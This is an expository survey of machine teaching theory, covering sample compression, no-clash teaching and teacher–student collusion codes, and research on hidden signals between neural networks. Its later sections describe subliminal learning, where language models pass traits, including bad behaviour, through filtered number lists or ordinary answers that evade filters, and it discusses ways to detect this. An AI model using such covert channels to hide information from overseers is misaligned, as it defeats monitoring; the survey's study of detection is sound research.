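An ideal teacher can choose any possible example, but Schut and colleagues had to find their prototypes in a collection of positions. Sample compression is closer to their situation. In a compression scheme, one player receives a labelled sample and passes on a few of its examples, perhaps with a short note, and the other must recover every label in the sample.

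Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, prove that a number of examples proportional to d² log² d, plus a note of about d log² d bits, is always enough. The best earlier bound that depended only on d was exponential. A team of AI agents found the proof autonomously.

Compression also explains why a short lesson can be evidence of generality. Suppose a student can recover the labels of 1,000 random positions from at most two of them, using a method fixed in advance. There are only about 500,000 ways to choose up to two positions, so the method can produce at most that many rules. A rule that is wrong on more than 2% of all positions has at most a 0.98⁹⁹⁸ chance of getting the other 998 right. Multiplying that chance by the number of possible rules gives a probability below 0.1% that the student ends up with such a rule. This calculation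 follows a theorem of Littlestone and Warmuth that Moran and colleagues restate.

This is evidence that the student has learned a general rule, but it applies only to new positions from the same source as the sample. If the researchers first searched for positions that fit the concept, as Schut and colleagues did, it is weak evidence of how the student would do on positions they would have discarded.

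### How the student's preferences change the count

Recursive teaching gives the student one order of preference among concepts. Gao and colleagues generalised this in 2017 to preference-based teaching, in which the student may have any order without cycles. As Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain it, the examples don't have to rule out every other concept, as long as the student prefers the intended concept to any others that remain. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples the hardest concept needs under the best possible order. For finite classes it equals the recursive teaching dimension, but it also covers many infinite classes that recursive teaching cannot handle.

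A researcher can't control the order in which a real student prefers concepts, and that order can change how many examples it takes to teach the same concept from the same class. A student who prefers the empty concept to all single-point concepts learns it from none, but one who considers it a last resort needs all n examples.

Suppose a student must learn which of 100 features of a position matter, knowing only that at most three do. If exactly two matter, a student with no preference among the sets that fit the labels has to see all 100 labels. Any unlabelled feature could be a third that matters, and if one of the two were unlabelled, the student could not tell that it belonged. A student who prefers smaller sets needs to see only the labels of the two that matter.

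Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019) studied students with a natural preference for short descriptions, who choose the shortest program consistent with the examples. The paper also measures a lesson by its total length instead of the number of examples, because a single very long example can carry a lot of information. The two measures differ little in chess, where all positions are about the same size, but the choice between them would matter if each example were a page of text.

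Which program is shortest depends on the programming language. Suppose two students are learning to recognise even numbers, and both first try "every number" and "no number". The first student's language has a short command for "even", so it tries "even" next. Two examples are enough to teach it: 3 is a no and 4 is a yes. The second student's language expresses comparisons more briefly than "even", so it tries every rule of the form "greater than k" or "less than k" before it considers "even". One yes and one no can never teach this student "even", because a comparison can always separate two numbers. It needs a third example, such as 5 being a no.

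Michie's decision-tree program is a practical example of the same effect. It failed on the raw coordinates, and the extra attributes made the right rule much shorter to state.

*On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (Sunde, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2024) studies a related model in which both concepts and examples have sizes that determine which lesson goes with which concept. It proves a conjecture about which class of a given size is hardest to teach. In that class, the table showing which examples fit which concepts contains the binary numbers counting up from zero. Roughly speaking, the concepts run through every combination of fits and misfits, so the teacher has little structure to use in choosing a lesson.

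### Concepts that need a curriculum

The measures so far count examples but leave out the work of finding a concept that fits them. Even when the examples contain enough information to identify a concept, finding it may take too long for any computer. In 1994 Kearns and Valiant showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that this is true of several important classes of concepts, including Boolean formulae, which combine yes-or-no inputs using "and", "or" and "not".

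*Teaching with IMPACT* (Trimbach and Littman, 2019) shows that a teacher can make these classes learnable by dividing the lesson into rounds. In each round, the teacher can withhold some examples but cannot invent any or change their labels. After each round, the student stores the rule it found and can build on it in later rounds.

One example is a rule with two inputs, a and b, that outputs yes when exactly one of them is 1. It is equivalent to "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The student can only combine two inputs at a time with a single "and" or "or", and it can negate either or both first. No such combination gives the right output for all four pairs of input values, so the teacher splits the rule into three parts.

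| a | b | Label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | shown | shown | shown |
| 0 | 1 | yes | withheld | shown | shown |
| 1 | 0 | yes | shown | withheld | shown |
| 1 | 1 | no | shown | shown | shown |

In round 1 the teacher withholds the only case where "a and not b" disagrees with the final label, so the student learns that part from the labels of the remaining cases. In round 2 the teacher does the same for "b and not a". In round 3 the student sees all four cases and finds that joining the two stored rules with "or" fits them all. For larger formulae, the teacher starts with the simplest parts and works up to the whole. At each step it shows either the examples where the part agrees with the final label or those where it disagrees, whichever group is larger, so the student always sees at least half of the examples.

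Trimbach and Littman tried this on strings of ten bits, where the answer was yes if an odd number of four particular bits were 1. An ordinary learner has no partial rule to start from, because knowing only three of the four bits doesn't help predict the answer. With about 100 training examples, the staged student reached 100% accuracy on new strings, while seven standard learning programs that received the full sample stayed within 10 percentage points of guessing.

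The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. It compares different learning programs as well as different lessons, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the curriculum. A student who knows what kind of rule to expect can also learn this one easily without help. If the only candidates are the 1,024 rules of this odd-or-even type, one for each choice of bits, the ten strings that contain a single 1 are enough to identify the rule. Even with random examples, such a student would usually need only about a dozen, since each one gives an equation to solve. The case that some concepts need a teacher rests on the cryptographic result, which applies to formulae in general.

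The curriculum also contains information that isn't in the examples. Trimbach and Littman note that a teacher could present the whole lesson at once by labeling each example with the rounds it appears in. To write those labels, the teacher must know how the rule breaks down into parts. A vector extracted from AlphaZero doesn't come with that breakdown, and Schut and colleagues taught each concept in a single stage. Some of the candidates they discarded might have been teachable in several stages.

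### Concept, class and student

A concept can have a small teaching set without being natural. For example, ten positions can be labelled yes or no in 1,024 ways, most of which follow no pattern. Suppose each labelling is a concept, and each concept also has a serial number, an extra position that it alone labels yes. The teacher can then convey any concept with one example, its serial number labelled yes. The VC dimension is still 10, but the teaching dimension is 1. This lesson meets the original, strict definition of a teaching set, and the student only needs to know the class. Theorists forbid teacher and student to agree on arbitrary codes, but that rule does not exclude this class, because each serial number distinguishes one concept from all the others.

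The count also gives little evidence of whether a concept is true. Reversing every yes/no label in a class leaves all the dimensions unchanged, because the same examples still distinguish the same concepts. In the ending with two bishops against a knight, "the bishops win" would take exactly as many examples to teach as Kling and Horwitz's mistaken "the bishops cannot win", provided that the rest of the class was reversed too.

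Shuffling the examples makes no difference either. If someone put 1,000 chess positions in a random order and defined a concept that applied to the first 400, a student who knew the order and expected the concept to stop applying at some point in it would learn the concept from positions 400 and 401. A chess player who saw the same two positions would learn nothing, because the concept is unrelated to anything players notice. A short lesson is informative because a real student comes with preferences that fit some concepts and not others.

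For a neural network, those preferences come from its design and earlier training, and nobody can write them down as an ordered list. So researchers cannot calculate the teaching dimension of a concept in AlphaZero, but they can measure how the student's held-out score rises as the lesson gets longer. Repeating the measurement with students of different designs would show how much the lesson's length depends on the student.

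## Collusion between teacher and student in teaching theory

A lesson can also be short because the teacher and student agreed beforehand on what each set of examples stands for. The student can then name a concept after seeing almost no evidence for it, which is enough to pass a teachability test that only counts correct answers. Teaching theorists call this collusion, or a coding trick.

### A codebook for ten points

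The class of all binary labellings of ten points contains 1,024 concepts. Without a code, the teacher has to show the student all ten points. The class's teaching dimension, recursive teaching dimension and VC dimension are all 10.

A teacher and student with a codebook need only four examples, because the codebook gives each labelling its own set of four correctly labelled points. Each labelling fits 210 such sets, one for each way of picking four points out of ten, and each set fits only 64 labellings, one for each way of labelling the other six points. Any 100 labellings therefore have 21,000 matching sets, counting repeats. No set is counted more than 64 times, so at least 329 different sets are among them. By the same calculation, a group of any size has at least as many matching sets as labellings. Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, then guarantees that every labelling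 can have its own set.

The student sees four labelled examples, looks them up in the codebook and names the labelling, although 63 others fit the same examples. If the other six points were the held-out cases, the student would get all six right, while a student without the codebook would average three. If lessons can vary in length, their length becomes part of the code and three examples are enough. There are 1,161 possible lessons of at most three examples, and a similar matching argument shows that each of the 1,024 labellings can have its own.

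Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, describe an even simpler trick. Teacher and student agree on a numbering of the concepts and the points. The teacher then shows point 1 to teach concept 1, point 2 to teach concept 2, and so on, whatever the concepts are. Moran and colleagues describe collusion as an agreement to encode the concept in some unnatural way instead of using the attributes that separate it from other concepts. "Unnatural" is hard to define, and Zilles and colleagues noted that the field had no generally accepted definition of collusion. They also pointed out that a human teacher and a machine may represent concepts too differently to agree on a numbering.

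### The Goldman and Mathias rule

Most of the field uses a rule from *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (Goldman and Mathias, 1993; journal version 1996). Under this rule, a student that has settled on a concept must keep it when given more examples that are consistent with it. If T(c) is the lesson for concept c, the student must name c whenever it sees a set of examples that contains T(c) and is consistent with c.

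Zilles and colleagues imagine an adversary who can add true examples to the lesson but cannot remove or change any. A student that gives the right answer whatever the adversary adds cannot be relying on the absence of some example, because the adversary could have added that example.

A student that waits until only one concept fits the examples obeys the rule, since further true examples cannot make a ruled-out concept fit again. So does a student that ranks the concepts in a fixed order and names the highest-ranked one that fits. Once it has named the right concept, further true examples can only rule out others.

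The codebook breaks the rule. Suppose labelling A's four examples also fit labelling B, and B's four also fit A. An adversary can then add B's examples to A's lesson, or A's to B's, and produce the same combined set. The rule requires the student to answer A if the original lesson was A's and B if it was B's, but the student sees the same set both times and can give only one answer.

Every codebook with four-example lessons for this class contains such pairs. If two labellings differ at only one point, at least one of their lessons must include that point to separate them. There are 5,120 pairs that differ at one point (1,024 labellings times ten points, halved because each pair is counted twice). Each example separates only one of these pairs, and the codebook contains 4,096 examples, so at least 1,024 pairs remain in conflict.

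### No-clash teaching

Two concepts clash if the lesson for each also fits the other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues define no-clash teaching as any assignment of lessons in which no two concepts clash. If T(c) is the lesson for concept c, this means that for every pair of different concepts c and c′, the combined lesson T(c) ∪ T(c′) contains a point that c and c′ label differently. The no-clash teaching dimension is the length of the longest lesson under the assignment that makes this length as small as possible.

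No teaching method that obeys the Goldman and Mathias rule has a smaller worst case. The argument about labellings A and B applies to any two concepts that clash, so every method that obeys the rule avoids clashes. Conversely, if no concepts clash, a student can obey the rule by looking for a concept that fits all the examples and whose own lesson is among them. At most one concept can meet both conditions, because if two did, each would fit the other's lesson and they would clash. Adding true examples leaves the original lesson in place, so the student still finds the same concept.

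With no-clash teaching, two points can be taught with one example. Call the points a and b.

| Label of a | Label of b | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | a is a no |
| yes | yes | a is a yes |
| yes | no | b is a no |
| no | yes | b is a yes |

A student shown a's label gives b the same label, and a student shown b's label gives a the opposite label. The first row's lesson, "a is a no", also fits the last row, but the last row's lesson, "b is a yes", does not fit the first, so the two rows do not clash. The other pairs can be checked the same way.

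For ten points, the teacher divides them into five pairs and shows one example from each. Two different labellings must differ within at least one pair, and the lessons for that pair prevent a clash, so five examples are enough. Five are also necessary, because the 1,024 lessons must prevent clashes between 5,120 pairs of neighbouring labellings, an average of five per lesson. The no-clash teaching dimension of this class is therefore exactly 5.

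| Method for all labellings of ten points | Examples in the longest lesson | Labellings that fit that lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching sets or recursive teaching | 10 | 1 |
| No-clash teaching | 5 | 32 |
| Codebook with lessons of equal length | 4 | 64 |
| Codebook with lessons of varying length | 3 | 128 |

It is debatable whether halving the lesson from ten examples to five involves collusion. The student infers each of the five missing labels from which point of the pair the teacher chose to show, although that choice is not evidence about the other point's label. The rule allows this because the adversary can only reveal missing labels, which will match what the student has already inferred.

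In other classes the saving is much larger. Simon (2022), in *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, builds classes from tournaments in which every player meets every other player once. Each player has a concept that labels the player and everyone they beat "yes" and everyone else "no". The lesson for that concept is the player, labelled "yes". For any two players, the loser's concept labels the winner "no", so the winner's lesson does not fit it and the two concepts do not clash. One example per concept is therefore enough, however many players there are. But if the results are random, about half the concepts fit each lesson. Simon proves that for some tournaments with n players, the recursive teaching dimension grows roughly as log₂ n.

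### An open question and a failed proof

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked whether the no-clash teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension. If it cannot, the best teaching method that the rule against collusion allows never needs more examples than the VC dimension, which governs how many random examples a learner needs.

No one has found a class whose no-clash teaching dimension exceeds its VC dimension. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, checked the classes in the literature whose recursive teaching dimension exceeds their VC dimension and found no example among them. They also note that a result by Chalopin and colleagues rules out such an example among maximum classes, which contain as many concepts as their VC dimension and number of points allow. For finite classes in general, the best known upper bound on the no-clash dimension is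 quadratic in the VC dimension. This bound was proved for recursive teaching, and it carries over because no-clash teaching never needs more examples.

Warmuth's class, named after Manfred Warmuth, is the smallest class whose recursive teaching dimension exceeds its VC dimension. Its five points can be arranged in a ring so that five of its ten concepts label only two adjacent points yes, and the other five also label the point opposite them yes. Its VC dimension is 2. Any two labelled examples fit two or three of the ten concepts, so no concept has a teaching set of two, and the recursive teaching dimension is 3. No-clash teaching needs only two examples. For a concept with two yes points, the teacher shows both. For a concept with three, the teacher shows the isolated one and the second of the adjacent two, going clockwise.

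In April, *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) announced a proof of the bound for all finite classes. For a class with VC dimension d, the procedure examines every set of d labelled examples. If a set fits exactly one concept, it becomes a lesson for that concept. The procedure then removes every concept that has a lesson and repeats with the rest.

This is a recursive teaching plan, since each lesson only has to separate its concept from those that remain. If the procedure always worked, every finite class would have a recursive teaching dimension no higher than its VC dimension. It fails on Warmuth's class, whose recursive teaching dimension is higher. The procedure cannot start there, because none of the 40 possible two-example sets (ten pairs of points, each labelled in four ways) fits exactly one concept.

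The error is in a lemma stating that some set of d examples always fits exactly one concept. Liu and Li argue that otherwise the class would shatter d + 1 points, contradicting its VC dimension. Two concepts that fit the same d examples must differ at some further point, but that point may depend on how the d examples are labelled. To shatter d + 1 points, the class needs a single further point where two such concepts differ for every labelling of the other d.

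The points of Warmuth's ring can be numbered from 1 to 5. Two concepts label points 1 and 2 yes and differ only at point 4. Two others label points 1 and 2 no but agree at point 4. The lemma therefore fails, although the procedure works on the class that Liu and Li use to illustrate it. This counterexample refutes the proof but not the conjecture, since Warmuth's class has a no-clash dimension of 2.

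*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) lists the question as open for finite classes in general, but settles it for classes defined by planar graphs. A planar graph is a set of dots joined by lines that can be drawn without crossing. Each dot defines a concept that labels the dot and its immediate neighbours "yes". *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) had shown that five examples per concept are always enough for these classes. Khazaliya and Kuske reduce this to two, and some planar graphs need two.

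This is enough to prove the conjecture for the whole family. If a class has VC dimension 1, its recursive teaching dimension is also 1, a result that Moran and colleagues credit to Kuhlmann, so its no-clash dimension is at most 1. If the VC dimension is 2 or more, a bound of two examples is already no larger than the VC dimension.

Planarity is a strong restriction. Khazaliya and Kuske note that any finite class can be represented by selected neighbourhoods in some graph, so a proof for all such selections would fully answer the question. They also prove that deciding whether one example per concept is enough for selected neighbourhoods is NP-complete, even in planar graphs, so there is probably no fast general method for finding the shortest no-clash lessons.

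### What the rule lets through

The one-example code for two points has a second version. When shown a's label, the student could give b the opposite label instead of the same one, and when shown b's label, give a the same label instead of the opposite one. The teacher would use the same four lessons, but each would stand for a different labelling than before. If the teacher used one version and the student the other, the student would always get the missing point wrong. They have to agree beforehand on which version to use, and the Goldman and Mathias rule does not forbid this.

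Fallat and colleagues regard this as a form of collusion and propose a stricter rule. For a finite class, there must be only one consistent way to match the set of lessons to the concepts. They prove that recursive teaching needs the fewest examples of any method that satisfies this rule. Under it, teaching the class of all labellings of ten points again takes ten examples, and teaching Warmuth's class takes three.

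Even the stricter rule allows shared preferences fixed in advance, and some are reasonable. Zilles and colleagues give an example with strings of four bits, where the concept requires certain bits to have certain values. The teacher labels 0100 and 0111 "yes". Four concepts of this type fit, including "every string is a yes", but most people would guess that the first bit must be 0 and the second must be 1. They assume that a helpful teacher would have varied any bit that did not matter. A student who reasons this way prefers the most specific concept that fits, and further true examples will not change its answer.

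A shared preference can also be arbitrary. Suppose the teacher and student secretly agree on two labellings of the ten points, with D as the student's default and C as its second choice. Before the lesson the student answers with D, so its baseline score does not show that it already knows C. The teacher then shows it one point that C and D label differently. The student switches to C, gets every held-out point right, and keeps C however many more true examples it sees.

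This arrangement does not lower the dimension of the class, which depends on the concept that is hardest to teach. But a teachability test usually examines one concept at a time, and the arrangement does reduce the number of examples needed to teach that concept.

### Adding true examples to a lesson

The rule suggests a check for a teachability test, although none of these theorists worked with trained networks. After the student has learned from the teacher's lesson, researchers give an identical student the same lesson plus extra true examples, which they choose themselves and label using an independent source. If the second student does clearly worse on the held-out cases, the first may have relied on which examples the teacher left out.

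A single extra example may not be enough to expose a code. A student with the four-example codebook could search a longer list for any entry it contains. Suppose researchers add three true examples, making seven. Eight labellings still fit, and seven of them are wrong. If the codebook was filled in roughly at random, the lesson for each wrong labelling has about a one in six chance of being among the seven examples, so there is about a 72% chance that at least one wrong labelling competes with the right answer. Researchers would need to repeat the check with several sets of extra examples, and preferably with several concepts.

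A lower score would not prove collusion, because the extra examples may come from a different kind of case or dilute the lesson. Researchers could add the same examples to a lesson chosen at random from true cases, which the teacher could not have used to send a code. The drop would be suspicious only if it were larger with the teacher's own lesson.

Real students are also more constrained than the theory assumes, because a network gives an answer even before its first lesson. Fallat and colleagues point out that the one-example code for two points works only if the student may have no answer before the lesson. If a student that obeys the rule starts with "both no", neither "a is a no" nor "b is a no" can change its answer. That leaves two single-example lessons for the three other labellings, so one of those labellings needs two examples.

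The check cannot detect no-clash codes or secret preferences, since both still work when true examples are added. Replacing examples is a better way to detect no-clash codes. If researchers choose at random which point of each pair to show, a student using the code for ten points gets the missing labels right only half the time, no better than guessing. By contrast, a student that learns a threshold from the two points on either side of it loses only a little accuracy if it sees points slightly further away.

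In the AlphaZero experiment, Schut and colleagues randomly split the prototypes into lesson and held-out positions. AlphaZero therefore could not select which prototypes its student saw, although the move probabilities in the lesson could still have carried other information.

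## Hidden signals between neural networks

In teaching theory, a codebook is an agreement that someone has to write, but two neural networks can arrive at a similar code through ordinary training, without anyone intending it. A network can also pick up a hidden signal, which is information in a lesson that its visible content does not express.

### Codes that develop in joint training

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained one network to choose examples of a concept and another to guess the concept from them. The usual procedure trains both networks together to reduce the student's errors, which doesn't require the examples to resemble the concept. The teacher could convey "dog" with a picture of a giraffe, as long as the student learned to guess "dog" from it.

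Milli and colleagues compared this with training the networks in turn. They first trained the student on random examples of each concept, then fixed its weights and trained the teacher to choose two examples for it. A student trained on random points from inside rectangles learns to guess rectangles that contain the points it is shown. The teacher can therefore help it most by showing two opposite corners, as human teachers also tend to do.

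| Concept | What a person would show | Trained in turn | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | Two opposite corners | Close to the corners | No clear relation to the rectangle |
| Lines of two typical lengths | One line of each length | Close to the two lengths | No clear pattern |
| Images sharing one to three properties, such as "red" | Two images with only those properties in common | 87% of the time | 0% |
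| A category in a hierarchy, such as "ape" | Images from two different branches of the category | 100% of the time | At most 20% |

In the rectangle task, students from both procedures could work out the concept from two examples. A test based only on the student's answers would have passed both the code and the sensible lesson.

Milli and colleagues then tested the second kind of teacher on people. In the line-length task, 30 people who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, against 8% for 30 people who saw random examples. In the image task, the scores were 76% and 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The gains were modest, perhaps because many people expected the lines to have one typical length instead of two. No one in either task saw examples from a jointly trained teacher, so the experiments do not show how poorly people would have learned from them.

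The researchers also tried giving the student its sensible start and then training both networks together. The resulting examples were no easier to interpret than those produced by training the networks together from the beginning. The student has to stay fixed while the teacher learns to choose examples, to prevent the two from developing a code. This condition held in the chess study, where nobody adjusted AlphaZero to suit its student.

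### Subliminal learning

Hidden signals can pass between networks without joint training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to the trait.

In their best-known experiment, the teacher was a language model with a standing instruction that it loved owls. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers and threw away any reply that contained anything else. The student began as a copy of the same model without the instruction, and they fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on the remaining lists. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* that the student, when asked for its favourite animal, chose the owl 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers trained to behave badly also passed on their bad behaviour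 through numbers.

The proposed explanation relies on the two networks starting from the same weights, θ. Suppose the teacher's own training moves it a short distance Δ, to θ + Δ. On any input, its output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

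ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the step leads in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the input. If Δ came from one training step on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step will also improve its performance on that task or leave it unchanged.

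For example, suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The teacher has moved by (0.3, 0.1), and the lesson contains a single unrelated input, (1, −1). The outputs differ by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With η = 0.5, the student moves by (0.1, −0.1). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of its move with Δ is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, so overall it has moved in the teacher's direction. If the networks had started from different weights, the gap between their outputs would have come mainly from the different starting points, and the guarantee would not hold.

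*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to networks with separate outputs for the task and for the lesson. It finds that the number of lesson outputs limits how much of the task can transfer. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the original proof holds only near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps keep moving the student toward the teacher.

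In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a teacher network and a student network, each with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with the ten outputs. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of digits correctly on average over 100 runs, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

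Each training step moved the student only very weakly towards digit classification. The steps were almost at right angles to those that would have improved its classification, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but the cosine was positive 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards better classification, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

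The hidden signal here carried a skill, so this result is more relevant to teachability tests than the transfer of a liking for owls. Such a test would have shown a large gain on unseen digits, even though the lesson contained no digits.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers when teacher and student came from different base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retested this with many more runs. They used small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, including versions of Pythia that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. They counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference.

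| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

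The medians cover only the runs that beat the controls. This hardly affects the median for the same model, because nearly all of its runs did. When both starting weights and data order differed, however, the median of 0.8 points excludes the 81% of runs that showed no clear effect. The real difference between related and unrelated students is therefore larger than the gap between the medians of 35.3 and 0.8 points.

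Still, the effect between unrelated models is real. When starting weights and data order differed, luck alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of runs above every control. One of these runs gained 61.1 points. In Pythia, the strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer between OLMo models with different starting weights and training texts was also weaker than transfer within one model, but the gap was smaller than in Pythia. Between models, 37% of runs beat the controls, with a median gain of 2.5 points, compared with 86% and 9.6 points within one model.

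The results changed when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written numbers. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next word. The teacher's preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students built on the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

Some of that signal was not very well hidden, because the probabilities covered animal names even where the text mentioned no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, excluding animal names from the training sharply reduced the transfer. Almost none of it remained in one direction between two Pythia models of different sizes, though some survived within a single model.

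### What carries the preference

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how numbers can pass a preference from teacher to student. Schrodi and colleagues trace it to divergence tokens, the rare places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiding those places from the student mostly removes the transfer.

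*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how the signal changes the student, whereas divergence tokens show only where the signal is. A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.

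On this account, the vector makes the model favour owls and also slightly changes its unrelated output, such as numbers, in ways peculiar to that model. A copy of the model can reproduce the altered numbers by acquiring the same vector, which makes it favour owls too. A different model would have to reproduce the numbers in some other way.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, support part of this account and dispute another part. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, and the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. This suggests the signal runs through accidental connections in the weights, since noise should weaken any connection based on meaning. But their students learned a steering vector only when the researchers had biased the teacher with one. When the teacher had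 a written instruction instead, students acquired the preference without learning a steering vector.

Tang and colleagues found a simpler carrier in Pythia. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order but kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. In OLMo they kept only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the carrier may differ from model to model.

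Transfer is also stronger when training is more restricted in how it can change the student's weights, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student that could change all its weights named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, while the most restricted student did so 87% of the time. Unrestricted students also acquired preferences, but needed far more data. Some studies found the effect only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which confines training to a small, restricted change in the weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concluded that LoRA was responsible. However, Tang and colleagues also saw transfer without LoRA, so it is not an artefact of that method.

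### An earlier checkpoint as the student

The gradient argument applies especially directly when the student is an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, because Δ is then the change produced by the teacher's later training. Near that checkpoint, a step towards the teacher's outputs on any positions will tend to move the student along the path the teacher took. The student may then improve on held-out cases because it is becoming more like its teacher in general, rather than because it learned a pattern from the lesson's positions.

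It is hard to say how much this weakens a pass by an earlier checkpoint. The argument is reliable only when Δ is small, and Δ can be large between a checkpoint and a finished network. Tang and colleagues also found that early checkpoints are often poor receivers. In their experiments with probabilities, a student taken after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, while students from 8,000 steps onwards did acquire the preference. The AlphaZero student learned from probabilities, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage with that kind of training.

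No one has shown a hidden signal in the chess study. The students' gains also have an ordinary explanation, since the lessons, unlike lists of numbers, were relevant to the test. The comparison lesson on random positions would have carried some of the same general pull towards the teacher, and subtracting its effect removes that part. But the pull grows with the gap between the two networks' outputs, and the researchers chose a checkpoint that disagreed with AlphaZero on most of the concept's positions. The concept lesson may therefore have pulled harder than the comparison lesson, in which case subtraction would not remove all of the pull.

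A teacher's probabilities can also leak answers that it has memorised. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) gave a teacher random points, each with one of three random labels, so there was no pattern to learn, and trained it until it had memorised them all. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points got about 50% of the remaining points right, against about 30% for students trained only on the labels. With enough probabilities, a student can reconstruct the teacher's whole input–output function, including the memorised answers. In the simplest version, the researchers calculated the student directly from the teacher's outputs, so it had no starting weights to share with the teacher.

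Testing the student on cases that are new to both networks prevents this kind of false pass. A random split into lesson and held-out cases does not prevent it if the teacher trained on both. Behrens and Zdeborová showed this with a teacher that had memorised sums in a form of clock arithmetic. Some of its students recovered all the memorised answers missing from their lesson, but they did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen.

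### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to use a student unrelated to the teacher. Different starting weights alone greatly reduced the effect in Pythia, and a different design and different training data make the two networks even less likely to share accidental connections. It would be better still if several such students passed, since one run in Pythia gained 61 points without shared starting weights or data order. But a failure is then harder to interpret, because an unrelated student may not be able to represent the concept at all.

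Using a student model unrelated to the teacher does not prevent hidden transfer when the lesson contains faint traces of the trait that any reader could pick up. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed preferences between different models through answers to ordinary questions, after removing every answer that seemed to reveal the preference. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often still find traces of the preference in the remaining answers. In a teachability test, such traces might be legitimate evidence for the concept, and the researchers would have to read the lesson to decide whether they are.

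A placebo teacher resembles the real one but lacks the trait. Tang and colleagues made theirs by training the same base model on similar documents that did not mention animals. Gisler and colleagues used the original model without the instruction. In a teachability test, the placebo would be a teacher without the concept, and it would be most informative if both teachers labelled both kinds of positions. Suppose that students who start with 20 correct answers out of 100 end with these scores on the concept's held-out positions:

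| Positions in the lesson | Real teacher | Placebo teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the concept | 35 | 30 |
| Prototypes of the concept | 55 | 38 |

The unrelated positions do not show the concept, so the 5-point difference in the first row suggests a hidden signal. In the second row, 17 points depend on the teacher having the concept, however it reached the student. If the hidden signal is equally strong in both lessons, 12 of those points came from what the prototypes show.

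Researchers can easily make a placebo when they put the trait into the teacher themselves. But AlphaZero's concepts developed together with the rest of its abilities, and no version of it lacks only one of them. As a rough substitute, researchers could remove the concept's vector from AlphaZero's activations while it labels the lesson, much as Blank and colleagues did with the owl-type preferences. They would need to check that AlphaZero still played well in other positions, because otherwise the placebo would just be a worse teacher.

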